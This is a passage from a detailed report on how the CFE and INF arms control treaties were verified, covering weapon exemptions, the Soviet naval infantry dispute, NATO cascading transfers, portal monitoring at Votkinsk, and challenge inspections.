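| Out of service and awaiting disposal | No more than eight sites, and 1 per cent of holdings or 250 weapons, whichever was greater | Locations, numbers and types |
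| Awaiting export or being refurbished for it | Away from declared military sites, or at no more than ten of them | Yearly numbers and the locations of larger stocks |
| Held by internal security forces | Only armoured combat vehicles and multi-purpose attack helicopters | Locations of infantry fighting vehicles; regional totals for the rest |
| In transit | No more than seven days, from and to places outside the treaty area | Nothing, unless they stayed longer |

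If a state reported an unusually high number of excluded weapons in more than two yearly exchanges in a row, the other states could ask it to explain. This safeguard was weak because a state could have kept a large stock "awaiting export" for two years before anyone was entitled to ask why, and the article set no penalty for an inadequate explanation.

The exemption for internal security forces, such as armed police, was the easiest to abuse, because these forces could use the same armoured vehicles as the army. Article XII therefore limited the exemption to 1,000 infantry fighting vehicles per state, and any above that number counted against the ceilings. All tanks and artillery in these forces counted.

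Each state was allowed 1,000 of these vehicles, so the breakup of the Soviet Union could in principle have turned one allowance into eight. At Oslo in June 1992, the members promised not to raise the number of these vehicles above its November 1990 level. States that had started with few could go up to 100 or to 5 per cent of their maximum for armoured vehicles, whichever was more.

### Disarming trainers and helicopters

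A state could also remove the weapon systems from some aircraft and helicopters so that they no longer counted, and keep flying them. This did much less damage than cutting a fuselage into three pieces, and was much easier to reverse.

The treaty did not count simple training aircraft, even those with limited weapons for practice. The Alpha Jet appears on both lists, with version A as a combat aircraft and version E as a trainer. Training versions of fighters and bombers were harder to classify because they could still fight. The treaty let a state reclassify seven of these models as unarmed trainers, all of Soviet design, including the MiG-21U and MiG-25U, and no models could be added to the list. Each state could reclassify up to 550 aircraft, about 11 per cent of the maximum number of combat aircraft any one state could hold.

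Technicians had to remove the fittings for weapons, the controls for selecting and firing them, and the aiming equipment, unless the aircraft also needed that equipment to navigate. They also removed the reconnaissance and electronic warfare systems and their antennae. If a weapon fitting was part of the airframe, they disabled it in place. They took out the weapon wiring or, where that was impractical, cut sections out of it. At least 42 days before disarming the first aircraft of a model, the owner sent the other states a diagram of its weapon systems and photographs of each component's position before and after removal.

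The owner then had to certify each aircraft as unarmed. It gave at least 15 days' notice, listing the serial numbers and the units that the aircraft came from and would go to. Inspectors could spend two days at the site, climb into the cockpit and have panels removed to see where the components had been, and the owner could not refuse.

An aircraft could be certified even if no inspectors came. But if any state reported a doubt within 30 days of hearing that the certification was finished, the reclassification wasn't complete until the states had resolved it. Inspectors at an air base could later look inside the aircraft again, in case a mechanic had put the removed parts back.

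The rules for helicopters were similar. An attack helicopter was one with guided weapons and an integrated system for aiming and firing them. Types designed mainly to use guided weapons, such as the American Apache and the Soviet Mi-24, counted in every version. Multi-purpose types, such as the British Lynx and the Soviet Mi-8, could become "combat support helicopters", which did not count, once technicians removed the fittings for guided weapons and the aiming systems with their wiring. They could keep their guns, bombs and unguided rockets.

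Inspectors could ask the owner to switch on a weapon component in a converted helicopter, but the owner could refuse. Each helicopter had to have its original serial number permanently stamped into a main part of the airframe, so that inspectors could tell converted helicopters from armed ones of the same type.

The negotiators made one exception for the Mi-24 helicopter, allowing the Soviet Union to leave up to 100 of the R and K versions out of its count. It used these versions for reconnaissance, spotting targets, and sampling for chemical, biological or radioactive contamination. Any above 100 counted, however they were equipped. In 1992 the eight successor states took over the quota of 100 as a shared total.

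### The naval infantry dispute

When the 22 signatories exchanged data in November 1990, the Soviet figures left out more than 6,000 weapons in the treaty area. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, an official American commentary, these weapons belonged to naval infantry (marines), coastal defence, the Strategic Rocket Forces, civil defence, internal security forces and DOSAAF, a paramilitary training organisation. Many had belonged to the army until the Soviet High Command transferred three motorised rifle divisions to naval infantry and coastal defence.

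The Soviet Union argued that the CFE Treaty did not cover naval forces. In December 1990 the American negotiator, James Woolsey, met the Soviet defence minister, Marshal Dmitriy Yazov, in Moscow. Yazov said that the equipment did not count under this treaty, though a future treaty on naval forces might cover it. Woolsey replied that the United States would accept this "over my dead body", according to the inspection history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists.

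The Western governments had the better reading of the text. Article III counted all weapons in the five categories unless it listed an exception, and it listed none for naval units. The data exchange rules also required states to report treaty-limited equipment held by armed forces other than the land and air forces. The Soviet side could have cited land-based naval aircraft, for which the members had agreed separate limits outside the treaty, but that agreement was in writing and no such document existed for naval tanks.

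The Western reading also mattered in practice, because the ceilings would have meant little if a state could remove a division from the count by transferring it to its navy.

In February 1991 the Soviet Union corrected its data and agreed to count DOSAAF's weapons and the tanks and artillery of its internal security forces, but it still left out almost 5,500 weapons. James Baker, the American secretary of state, announced that President Bush would not send the treaty to the Senate. In March, Soviet officials offered to count half of about 5,000 disputed weapons, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Offer U.S. ‘Half a Loaf’ on European Arms Treaty* reported. American officials found this encouraging but insufficient. When the Soviet foreign minister asked Baker to reconsider, Baker answered, "Twenty-two countries have signed this treaty, and only one has changed the rules." Britain also rejected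 the claim that a transfer to naval command took equipment out of the treaty, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 15 March 1991 vol 187 c711W* (1991).

The breakthrough came in late May, when Mikhail Gorbachev sent General Moiseyev, the chief of the General Staff, to Washington. Moiseyev had orders "not to come home without this problem being resolved", according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security*. The Soviet and US governments settled most of the terms between themselves, and Germany, Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia complained about being left out.

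The Soviet Union announced the settlement at a conference of all the signatories in Vienna on 14 June 1991. It set a maximum for each of the disputed forces:

| Force | Tanks | Armoured vehicles | Artillery | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal defence | 813 | 972 | 846 | Offset by cuts elsewhere |
| Naval infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 | Offset by cuts elsewhere |
| Strategic Rocket Forces | 0 | 1,701 | 0 | Exempt |

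The naval and coastal units kept their weapons, but the Soviet Union had to reduce its other forces by the same number, 3,738 in all, so that its total, including the naval weapons, would fit within its limits. The rocket forces' armoured vehicles, all personnel carriers, fell under the exemption for internal security. American experts accepted this partly because they worried about the safety of Soviet nuclear materials if the country became less stable.

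The extra cuts were less severe than they sound. The Soviet Union could remove 753 armoured vehicles, a fifth of the extra cuts, from the count by converting MT-LBs into look-alikes. The American commentary claims only that this change reduced the number of troops an MT-LB could carry. The Soviet Union had to destroy or convert half of the remaining weapons inside the treaty area. It could move the other half out and scrap an equal number of weapons beyond the area, where other states had no right to inspect the destruction. American lawyers pointed out that half of 933 tanks is 466.5, and the Soviet negotiators called destroying half a tank "absurd" and agreed to 467.

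The inspection terms for naval and coastal units were also weaker than usual. These units were open only to challenge inspections, which a state could refuse under the treaty, although the Soviet Union promised effective verification and detailed data on them.

Neither side had to admit that it had misread Article III. The Soviet Union made its commitments in a statement that was legally binding but "outside the framework of the Treaty". The drafters referred to weapons "in the Treaty-limited categories" to avoid saying whether the treaty limited them. The other 21 signatories accepted the statement in identical replies, and Bush sent the treaty to the Senate on 9 July. The compromise brought almost all of the naval weapons' numbers under the ceilings without renegotiating the treaty.

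### Physical features, owners and uses

An inspector could check a physical feature by measuring a gun or opening a hatch. Ownership was harder to check because a tank looks much the same in a naval unit as in an army one, so the inspector had to rely on the state's account of its own chain of command. Use could be even harder to check, because an inspector who found a tank at a test centre could not tell from the tank whether its owner used it "exclusively" for research.

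A state could also transfer a weapon to another organisation without altering it. FAS notes that Soviet data for November 1990 left out armoured vehicles in units under the KGB, the security service, and that the government later moved those units to the Defence Ministry. Article XII required a state to notify the others when it moved most kinds of treaty-limited weapons from its armed forces to another organisation, but not when it moved them within the armed forces, such as from the army to the navy.

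Physical tests had a different weakness, which a performance threshold for AI chips might share. An owner could make only the smallest change that met the rule, and the MT-LB is the clearest case. But a state at least had to alter each vehicle, and inspectors could see whether it had.

In the June settlement, the Soviet Union accepted that every land-based weapon in the five categories counted "irrespective of assignment", unless the treaty or one of the accompanying statements made an exception. This rule covered the weapons of civil defence units, which the Soviet Union had also refused to count.

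## Why did NATO states pass weapons to allies instead of scrapping them?

A NATO state with too many tanks could give the extra ones to an ally instead of cutting them up, and the ally could cut up older tanks in their place. Practitioners called this cascading. NATO states moved more than 4,200 weapons this way, about three-quarters of them to Greece and Turkey.

### How a transfer changed what each state had to destroy

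Because the CFE Treaty's main ceilings applied to whole groups of states, Article VIII let a state lower its reduction liability if an ally in the same group reported a matching increase. The ally could either increase its holdings, within its own maximum, or take on a larger reduction liability. The official American commentary, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article VI*, explains that negotiators wrote this rule so that states could pass on surplus equipment. The rule applied from signature, so transfers did not have to wait for ratification.

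Suppose a donor holds 1,100 tanks and may keep 1,000, while its ally holds 500 older tanks and may keep 500.

| | At the start | Donor scraps 100 of its own | Donor gives away 100 and the ally scraps 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor's tanks | 1,100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ally's older tanks | 500 | 500 | 400 |
| Ally's newer tanks | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 1,600 | 1,500 | 1,500 |

Either way, 100 tanks are scrapped and the alliance ends up with 1,500. With the transfer, however, the alliance scraps 100 of its oldest tanks and keeps 100 better ones. Those better tanks now belong to the ally and make up a fifth of its force. The scrapping also moves to the ally's country, so inspectors would have to go there to see it.

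If the ally had held only 400 tanks, it could have taken the 100 without scrapping any. The alliance would then have kept 1,500 tanks, instead of the 1,400 it would have had if the donor had scrapped the 100. The American commentary acknowledges that such transfers could lower a group's total liability, and notes that many NATO members held less than their maximum in several categories. The transfers were consistent with the treaty, which limited how many weapons a group could keep but did not fix how many it had to destroy.

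### What moved, and to whom

The United States was by far the largest donor. According to FAS, it gave away 1,994 tanks, 636 armoured vehicles and 180 pieces of artillery. Germany gave 287 tanks, 437 armoured vehicles and 131 pieces of artillery, and the Netherlands gave 169 tanks, 104 armoured vehicles and 171 pieces of artillery. Italy sent 97 armoured vehicles to Turkey.

The table shows the total each recipient got, based on the same American figures from August 1994. The last column compares the tanks each country received with the maximum it had notified in 1990.

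| Recipient | Donors | Tanks | Armoured vehicles | Artillery | Tanks received as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | United States, Germany, Italy | 1,017 | 534 | 203 | 36% |
| Greece | United States, Germany, Netherlands | 840 | 350 | 255 | 48% |
| Spain | United States | 311 | 100 | 24 | 39% |
| Denmark | Germany | 110 | 0 | 0 | 31% |
| Norway | United States, Germany | 92 | 136 | 0 | 54% |
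| Portugal | United States, Germany, Netherlands | 80 | 154 | 0 | 27% |
| Total | | 2,450 | 1,274 | 482 | |

The last column shows that the programme could replace almost half of Greece's permitted tank force within a few years, and more than half of Norway's.

The British government gave Parliament rather different figures. In January 1995 a minister said that Greece had received about 1,110 armoured vehicles and 350 pieces of artillery, and Turkey about 200 armoured vehicles and 830 pieces of artillery, according to Hansard (1995), the official record of debates. Someone may have mixed up the columns, because the 350 and the 200 closely match the American table if the two categories are swapped, but the other two figures do not match either way. The American figures are probably more reliable because they list each donor separately and the totals add up.

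### The tanks nobody wanted

The United States had to cut its holdings by 1,898 tanks, 375 armoured vehicles and 109 pieces of artillery. It gave away more than that in every category, so it could apparently have met its obligations without scrapping anything. It still destroyed 639 M-47 tanks, a design from the early 1950s, and four M-44 howitzers. Italian contractors cut up 632 of the tanks at Buccino between January and November 1993, and the rest went to an American depot at Germersheim, in Germany. FAS calls the M-47s "excess", and presumably no ally wanted tanks that old when it could get newer ones free.

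The transfer figures cover the weapons each country received but not those it destroyed in exchange, so it is harder to say which models the recipients scrapped, though they had good reason to choose their oldest.

### Who paid

The recipients got the weapons free under a law Congress passed in December 1991. It let the President give away tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery that the United States had held in the CFE treaty area when the treaty was signed and that American forces there no longer needed. The law's aims, set out in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, were to strengthen NATO's forces, make their equipment more alike, and share the burden of defence more evenly. The President had to notify Congress at least 15 days before each transfer.

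NATO's infrastructure programme, a common fund, paid to inspect, repair and move the weapons and, if necessary, to destroy the recipient's old ones. The United States contributed 27.8 per cent of the fund's budget, according to GAO's *Security Assistance* (1993). Britain took no part in the transfers but helped pay for them through the fund.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff told GAO that giving the equipment away cost the United States less than destroying it. This is plausible because the other members paid nearly three-quarters of the bill. NATO as a whole did not necessarily save money, since the fund had to pay for repairs and shipping, and when a recipient was already at its maximum, somebody still had to destroy one old weapon for every new one that arrived. The cash savings came from transfers to allies that were below their maximums.

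### The case for cascading

The better economic argument is that cascading kept the more valuable weapons in use. GAO's *Greece and Turkey* (1995) valued the treaty equipment that the United States gave those two countries at about $940 million. If the United States had destroyed that equipment instead, Greece and Turkey would have kept their old tanks, and any government that wanted to modernise would have had to buy replacements, which the treaty allowed.

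Cascading also made NATO's armies more alike. Armies that use the same tank can share spare parts, ammunition and training. In January 1995 the British government defended the programme by saying that it let NATO make the most of its defence capabilities.

Even with the programme, every NATO member had met its reduction goals by November 1995, according to FAS, and both groups of states were below their ceilings in all five categories. Each transfer also left a record that showed other governments where the obligation had gone, because a state could not report a lower liability until an ally had reported the matching change.

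### The case against, and the Greek and Turkish tanks

Critics objected that the treaty was meant to make Europe's armies less dangerous, but cascading left some of them better armed. NATO hardly disputed this. *Nato adds fuel to Balkans arms race* (Block, 1993, The Independent) quoted a NATO source as saying in August 1992 that the weapons would "significantly improve Turkey's fighting capability".

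Greece and Turkey had argued over the Aegean Sea for decades. In 1993, many people feared that the war in Yugoslavia would spread to Macedonia or Kosovo and draw in Greece and Turkey on opposite sides. The British American Security Information Council (BASIC), a think tank, warned that NATO might be contributing to that danger. Malcolm Rifkind, the British defence secretary, replied that the Yugoslav war gave him no reason to change the programme.

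Block also reported that, according to independent experts, Greece and Turkey were apparently failing to destroy their old tanks as new ones arrived. Three months later, the British government answered that each had destroyed more than 100 and that both would continue, according to Hansard (1993). A second answer in Hansard shows that Greece had received 843 tanks by then and Turkey 837. Both figures are lower than BASIC's July figures of 916 and 1,057, so BASIC may have counted tanks that had not yet been delivered.

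The government's reply was accurate but not very reassuring. BASIC put Greece's force before the transfers at 1,879 tanks. If Greece had added 843 and destroyed only a little over 100, it would have had about 2,600 in October 1993, nearly 900 more than its maximum of 1,735. This was legal because the maximums did not take effect until November 1995. According to the American commentary, a state did not have to hold fewer weapons during the reduction period than before it. The experts had noticed a real build-up, but it was temporary, and Greece and Turkey both met their goals by the deadline.

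The treaty also limited how many tanks the two countries could have in the long run. Greece, Turkey and Norway were in the flank zone, the treaty's outer region, where each group could have no more than 4,700 tanks in active units. NATO could not use storage sites there to get round the limit. The three countries' maximums add up to exactly 4,700, so one could raise its maximum only if another lowered its own.

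The ceilings did not limit the weapons' quality. Natalie Goldring, an analyst at BASIC, said that the United States had "vastly increased the ability of Greece and Turkey to fight each other", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shares Weaponry With World, Report Says*. But Marcy Agmon of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, ranked surplus transfers among the less threatening issues in American military assistance.

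Congress had tried to deal with this risk by requiring the President to keep the transfers consistent with the military balance in the eastern Mediterranean. GAO valued the American equipment at $567 million for Turkey and $373 million for Greece, a ratio of about three to two. Such a balance might have kept either country from gaining a clear advantage, but it would not have made a war between them less destructive. I think Goldring was right about the weapons, even though neither country exceeded the treaty's limit on tanks.

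### Could the weapons be used inside Turkey?

Turkey was also fighting Kurdish insurgents in its south-east, much of which was outside the treaty area. The boundary ran from Turkey's eastern border to the Mediterranean and left out the land bordering Syria, Iraq and Iran (Hansard, 2003). Vehicles that Turkey kept outside the area did not count towards its limit, and inspectors had no right to look for them there.

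Turkey could therefore have sent donated troop carriers to the fighting without other members seeing them in an inspection. It could also have kept the donated vehicles in the west and sent its older ones, with much the same effect. But the exclusion shows only that Turkey had the opportunity. Block's article, though very critical of the programme, gives no example of a donated weapon used against the insurgents.

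### What the eastern states could do

The Warsaw Pact states formally had the same right to transfer weapons within their group. In 1991, Congress required the President to report every year on such transfers by eastern states as well as by NATO members.

But the eastern states had much less room to pass weapons to each other. Their maximums added up to exactly the group's ceiling in every category, while NATO had left 858 tanks of its allowance unassigned. The eastern group also held over 13,000 more tanks than it could keep. A Soviet ally at its maximum could have accepted newer tanks only by scrapping more old ones, and few of these governments had money to spare for that. They were also trying to get Soviet forces out of their countries, so they probably had little interest in more Soviet equipment. Attack helicopters were an exception, because the group was below its ceiling and could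 have moved some without destroying any.

After the Soviet Union broke up, its successors could transfer weapons to one another, but they first had to agree on who owned the weapons and who was obliged to reduce them. GAO found that in 1993 Armenia, Azerbaijan and Georgia had still not accepted responsibility for equipment that Russia said they held above their limits.

The Soviet Union had already used a simpler way to avoid destroying weapons, which was to move them east of the Urals, where they no longer counted toward the treaty's ceilings. According to FAS, it moved more than 50,000 in the last months of the negotiations, about twelve times as many as NATO states later passed to one another. This was also legal before signature. Most of the weapons NATO states transferred still counted toward the ceilings, however, and recipients had to scrap old ones if they went over their maximums.

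The United States may also have sent some of its surplus out of the treaty area. GAO lists 700 M60A1 tanks as delivered to Egypt "under Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty", after the government notified Congress of them in fiscal year 1990. The label is puzzling because Egypt was not a party to the treaty and could not have taken over any reduction liability.

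## How did each side check that weapons had not been left out?

An inspector who watched a missile burn could be sure that it was gone, but not that the owner had no others elsewhere. Both treaties therefore required states to declare what they held and where, and let other members check those declarations on site. INF inspectors visited almost every declared site. CFE inspectors could visit only a sample but, unlike INF inspectors, could also ask to search undeclared places.

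### From the first declaration to the closed base

The INF parties first exchanged figures for 1 November 1987, shortly before they signed the treaty. They updated the figures when it entered into force in June 1988, but the two sets, as Richter gives them, did not match.

| | November 1987 | Mid-1988 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet intermediate-range ballistic missiles | 826 | 809 | −17 |
| Soviet SSC-X-4 cruise missiles | 84 | 80 | −4 |
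| Soviet shorter-range missiles | 926 | 957 | +31 |
| American intermediate-range missiles | 689 | 677 | −12 |
| American shorter-range missiles | 170 | 169 | −1 |
| Soviet sites | 133 | 130 | −3 |
| American sites | 34 | 31 | −3 |

The number of sites changed mostly because the first lists had counted some facilities twice when they shared a location. The changes in missile numbers are harder to explain, but they may not have been errors. The ban on production began only in June 1988, so Soviet factories could legally have finished a few dozen more missiles after the first count. Test launches before that date could account for some of the decreases.

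In the baseline inspections, from 1 July to 29 August 1988, each side checked the other's updated figures. American teams inspected all 130 Soviet sites except the missile plant at Votkinsk, where inspectors kept a permanent watch from outside. Soviet teams carried out 31 inspections of American sites.

Inspectors gave the host at least 16 hours' notice of their arrival but did not name the site they wanted to inspect until at least four hours after landing. The host then had one hour to stop missiles and equipment from leaving that site, and nine hours to get the team there. Inspectors could guard the exits and search any building, vehicle or container large enough to hold a banned item.

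The first American team, under Lieutenant Colonel Lawrence Kelley, went to an SS-20 base at Rechitsa, in Belarus. The base commander gave the inspectors a site diagram and the number of items they should find. They searched the whole site in about eight hours, a third of the time allowed, according to Harahan.

Inspectors needed reliable measurements of the missiles to decide which spaces were large enough to search. A country that overstated a missile's length could have kept inspectors out of spaces where the missile would fit. An American team under Commander John Williams therefore went to six Soviet elimination sites, chose one missile and one launcher of each type at random, and measured them. A Soviet team measured the American weapons. Later inspectors used these measurements as their standard.

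During the baseline period, inspectors recorded 7,681 missiles, launchers and other listed items, 90 fewer (about 1 per cent) than the 7,771 the two sides had declared. Harahan does not explain the difference, but Soviet crews had started destroying missiles before the inspections ended, so some items had probably been destroyed before a team arrived. Richter concludes that the inspections generally confirmed the declarations.

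After that, each side updated its figures every six months and reported each movement of missiles or launchers within 48 hours of completing it. Inspectors returning to a base could compare what they found with the previous count and the reported movements.

When an owner declared it had finished with a base, the other side had 60 days to carry out a closeout inspection. The inspectors checked that the missiles and equipment were gone and that the owner had destroyed or converted the structures that supported them. They also visited former missile factories. In July 1988, American teams confirmed that production had stopped at the SSC-X-4 plant in Sverdlovsk and the SS-23 plant in Petropavlovsk.

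An owner could still have brought missiles back to a closed base, so the treaty also allowed short-notice inspections for 13 years. Each side could carry out 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, a total of 185. The German verification centre recorded 74 INF inspections at 12 sites in Germany between 1989 and 1998, most of them before June 1991.

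The Soviet Union had converted some SS-20 bases for the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. American inspectors at these bases had to check that a canister declared to hold an SS-25 did not hold an SS-20. From December 1989, they could use radiation detectors that both sides had agreed on. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one, so their radiation differed and inspectors could tell them apart without opening the canister.

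Satellites and other national technical means helped each side check between visits. Up to six times a year, the United States could ask the Soviet Union to open the roofs of the shelters at an SS-25 base and move the missiles and launchers into the open. The Soviet Union had six hours to comply and then had to leave everything on view for another six hours. The United States had this right for at most three years.

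Inspectors could not visit undeclared sites, even on short-notice inspections, and this was the main gap in the system. General Lajoie, who ran the American inspection agency, correctly said in 1988 that the treaty was "not an anytime/anywhere regime", although Richter describes the short-notice inspections as "anytime, anywhere". To find a missile hidden at an undeclared site, the other side would have had to rely on satellites, spies or defectors.

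### Watching the factory gates

Counting existing missiles would have been little use if a factory could secretly make more. The INF treaty therefore let each side keep up to 30 inspectors at the gates of one plant in the other country, day and night, for up to 13 years.

The Americans went to the Votkinsk Machine Building Plant, about 1,000 kilometres north-east of Moscow, in a city closed to foreigners. The plant had assembled the SS-12, SS-20 and SS-23, and was still assembling the SS-25. The first stage of the SS-25 looked much like that of the SS-20, and both missiles left the plant in similar canisters and railcars. According to The Moscow Times, the worry was that the Soviet Union might sneak out an SS-20 inside a slightly larger SS-25.

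The two missiles were easier to tell apart by their second stages, which were 2.87 metres long on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres long on the SS-25. The SS-25 also had a third stage. But a closed canister hid these differences, which was why the Americans wanted an X-ray machine.

Every vehicle big enough to carry an SS-20, or its longest stage, had to leave through one gate with a road and a railway line. Sensors could monitor the two other exits, and inspectors patrolled the 4.7-kilometre perimeter on foot. They could not enter the plant. What they could do at the gate depended on the vehicle:

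| Vehicle | What inspectors could do |
|---|---|
| Too small or too light to carry an SS-20 or its longest stage | Weigh and measure it, then let it go |
| Large and heavy enough, but declared to hold no such missile | Look inside; the plant had to show that any large container held nothing banned |
| Declared to hold a missile at least as large and heavy as an SS-20 | Measure and weigh the canister and take an X-ray image of it |

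Eight times a year, the inspectors could also choose a canister and have it opened so they could look inside. The plant could not know in advance which canisters they would choose.

The Soviet inspectors went to Hercules Plant No. 1 at Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II until 1987. The United States did not make a permitted missile that resembled a banned one, so inspectors were less necessary there. Harahan says the plant was included for reciprocity.

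Between 400 and 500 vehicles went in and out of the Magna plant each week. The Soviet team watched every vehicle that left and could inspect any that carried cargo larger than the first stage of a Pershing II, which the two sides put at 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres across. The two sides reduced the length to 3.25 metres in December 1989. The inspectors used a tape measure and a fixed rod. They had the right to install an X-ray machine but chose not to.

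Portal monitoring gave good evidence about what left these two plants, but it covered only one plant in each country. A government could have tried to cheat by assembling missiles elsewhere, although it would have needed to move workers, tooling and rocket stages without foreign intelligence noticing.

### The X-ray dispute of 1990

Inspectors arrived at Votkinsk in July 1988, but the American machine, called CargoScan, was not fully installed until January 1990. Until then, the inspectors relied on measuring the canisters and on their limited right to look inside.

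In late February 1990, Soviet officials objected to how the Americans planned to run the machine. They were concerned about radiation safety, the storage of images on magnetic tape, and the procedures for operating it jointly. The American commander at the site, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, replied that the treaty and an agreement signed two months earlier already authorised the system.

On 1 March a railcar came out carrying a missile. Peterson's team measured it and asked to scan it. The Soviet side refused because it had not yet accepted that CargoScan was ready. Both sides agreed to keep the railcar in a building inside the American compound while their governments discussed the problem, and the inspectors watched it for eight days.

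On the evening of 9 March the plant's officials announced that they were taking the railcar away. Peterson protested that they were denying the United States its treaty rights. He had the railcar photographed and asked the Soviet side to open the canister, which they did. Two more railcars with missiles left the same day. Inspectors examined them by hand but could not scan them.

James Baker, the American secretary of state, protested to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. Each government sent experts to Votkinsk, and after five days of talks they agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without weakening the machine. It was working by the end of March.

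The dispute does not show that the Soviet Union was smuggling out SS-20s. The Americans had looked inside the first canister, and a government trying to hide a missile would probably not have left it where they could see it for eight days. The evidence about the other two missiles was weaker, since nobody had looked inside their canisters. The Soviet concerns may have been genuine, because the X-rays could reveal details of a missile still in service. But the incident showed that the right to use an instrument was of little use until both sides had agreed how to operate it.

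### How the CFE Treaty sampled its members

The CFE states had far too many units for inspectors to visit them all. Each state told the others how many treaty-limited weapons it had, by type, unit and location. It did so at signature, soon after entry into force, and then every December. It also had to report large changes in a unit's holdings between these exchanges.

Each unit or storage site that held such weapons was an "object of verification". The treaty's inspection protocol set each state's inspection quota as a percentage of its objects, so a state with a large army had to accept more visits. The table shows the quotas for an imaginary state with 200 such objects and no foreign forces on its territory.

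| Period | Share open to declared-site inspection | Declared-site inspections | Challenge inspections, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 120 days | 20% | 40 | 6 |
| Each year of reductions | 10% | 20 | 3 |
| 120 days after reductions | 20% | 40 | 6 |
| Each later year | 15% | 30 | about 7 |

A state could not refuse a declared-site inspection within its quota. As under the INF Treaty, the inspection team announced its arrival in advance but named the site only after landing. The team was then briefed on how many weapons were present and compared this number with the state's declaration and what it could see. The host could cover sensitive objects, and the team could not insist on entering spaces too small to hold a treaty-limited weapon.

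Inspecting a sample of units could catch a state that cheated on a large scale. Suppose the imaginary state kept undeclared tanks at 10 of its 200 units, and inspectors chose 40 units at random. They would have about a 90 per cent chance of visiting at least one of the 10. If the state kept all its extra tanks at a single unit, the chance would fall to 20 per cent. Inspections of declared sites would never find tanks kept at a site the state had not declared.

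Challenge inspections were meant to cover undeclared places. A state could ask to search any area of up to 65 square kilometres inside the treaty's boundaries, as long as no two points were more than 16 kilometres apart. The treaty limited these inspections to 15 per cent of the declared-site inspections in the host country until 120 days after the reductions ended, and to 23 per cent after that.

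The host could refuse a challenge inspection, but it then had to give the other state all reasonable assurance that the area held no treaty-limited weapons. This weakened the right to inspect, because a state with tanks hidden in a forest could turn the inspectors away and offer assurances instead. But every other member would then know which area to watch by satellite, and a state that kept refusing would have had trouble persuading anyone that it had no hidden weapons.

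The CFE Treaty allowed challenge inspections, which the INF Treaty did not. The CFE states needed them more, because a tank is easier to hide than an SS-20 regiment.

### Fifty thousand weapons beyond the Urals

A declaration was false if it left out a weapon that the treaty required the state to list, but a state could lawfully leave out weapons the treaty did not cover, even if other members objected. The naval infantry dispute was about whether the treaty covered the weapons in question. The weapons the Soviet Union moved beyond the Urals were more clearly exempt, because they were outside the treaty's geographic area.

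The Soviet Union had moved more than 50,000 weapons out of the treaty area before it signed, so it did not have to declare or reduce them.

The transfer greatly reduced the destruction that the treaty required. If the 50,000 weapons had still been in Europe, the Warsaw Pact would have had to give up about 85,000 instead of 34,665.

NATO governments complained that the Soviet Union had avoided destroying most of its surplus and that it might one day bring the weapons back. The second complaint was less serious, because any weapon that returned would have counted against the ceilings again, and moving thousands of tanks back over the Urals by rail would have been hard to hide from satellites. The transfer did not defeat the treaty's main aim, which was to prevent a surprise attack in Europe.

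The Soviet Union nevertheless agreed to scrap some of the weapons. On 14 June 1991, the day it settled the naval infantry dispute, it pledged to destroy or convert at least 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armoured vehicles and 7,000 pieces of artillery east of the Urals by the end of 1995. It also said it would not build up a strategic reserve there with the weapons it had moved. The pledge was a political commitment without the legal force of the treaty.

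These 14,500 weapons were less than 30 per cent of those moved. Russia inherited most of the task and missed the deadline, which led to the looser terms of 1996.

The pledge still achieved something, since the treaty did not require Russia to destroy any of these weapons. But the other states gave up their best chance to have more destroyed when they signed a treaty that counted weapons only from the day of signature. An earlier cut-off date would have brought many of the 50,000 into the count, though Moscow might not have accepted one.

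### The SS-23s in Eastern Europe

The SS-23 case was harder to judge. The Soviet Union had declared 239 of these missiles and destroyed all of them by the end of 1989. In March 1990 East Germany disclosed that it also had SS-23s, 24 of them according to Richter. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria turned out to have some too. The Soviet declarations had included none of these missiles.

The Soviet Union said it had supplied the missiles to its allies before it signed the treaty, and that they carried conventional warheads. If so, the missiles were no longer Soviet. The treaty required each party to eliminate "its" missiles, and only the United States and the Soviet Union were parties, so by this account the Soviet declaration was complete.

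American officials suspected that the Soviet Union had kept more control over the missiles than it admitted. If it still owned them, or if its forces decided how they could be used, it had failed to declare dozens of banned missiles. The date of the transfer also mattered, because giving a missile away after the treaty took effect would not have released the Soviet Union from its legal duty to destroy it.

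Another question was whether the Soviet Union had nuclear warheads ready for its allies' missiles. If so, it should have eliminated the missiles' reentry vehicles, as the United States had agreed to do for West Germany's Pershing IAs. Richter notes that only American and Soviet forces held nuclear warheads in peacetime, so a missile could belong to an ally and still have a Soviet warhead ready for it.

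The US government took the case seriously enough that the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency sent Congress a separate report on it in September 1991, according to the notes to Harahan's book. Even if the transfers were lawful, the Soviet Union appeared to American critics to have acted in bad faith, because it had argued at length about West Germany's Pershing IAs without mentioning that its own allies had comparable missiles.

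But the Americans had helped create the gap. Richter writes that the Soviet Union had wanted a multilateral treaty that would oblige West Germany to scrap its missiles, while the United States insisted on a bilateral one. A multilateral treaty could also have covered the East German, Czechoslovak and Bulgarian SS-23s.

Excluding the missiles themselves was probably lawful if the allies really owned them before the treaty was signed. The charge about nuclear reentry vehicles is stronger, because it concerns equipment that the Soviet Union would have kept for itself. Both points depended on transfer documents, command arrangements, and whether the missiles had fittings for nuclear warheads, so an inspector could not have settled either by counting missiles at a base.

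The owners eventually chose to destroy the missiles, and INF inspectors did not verify the work. Germany finished destroying the East German missiles in November 1991, the Czech Republic finished its share in 1996, and Slovakia finished in October 2000. Bulgaria destroyed its last SS-23 in October 2002, more than a year after the right to carry out INF inspections expired.

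## How much was destroyed, how fast and at what cost?

The INF parties destroyed every missile they had declared and finished on time. The CFE states had about eighteen times as many weapons to reduce. By their deadline in November 1995 they had completed 95 per cent of the reductions, and most of the shortfall was in former Soviet republics.

### 2,692 missiles in three years

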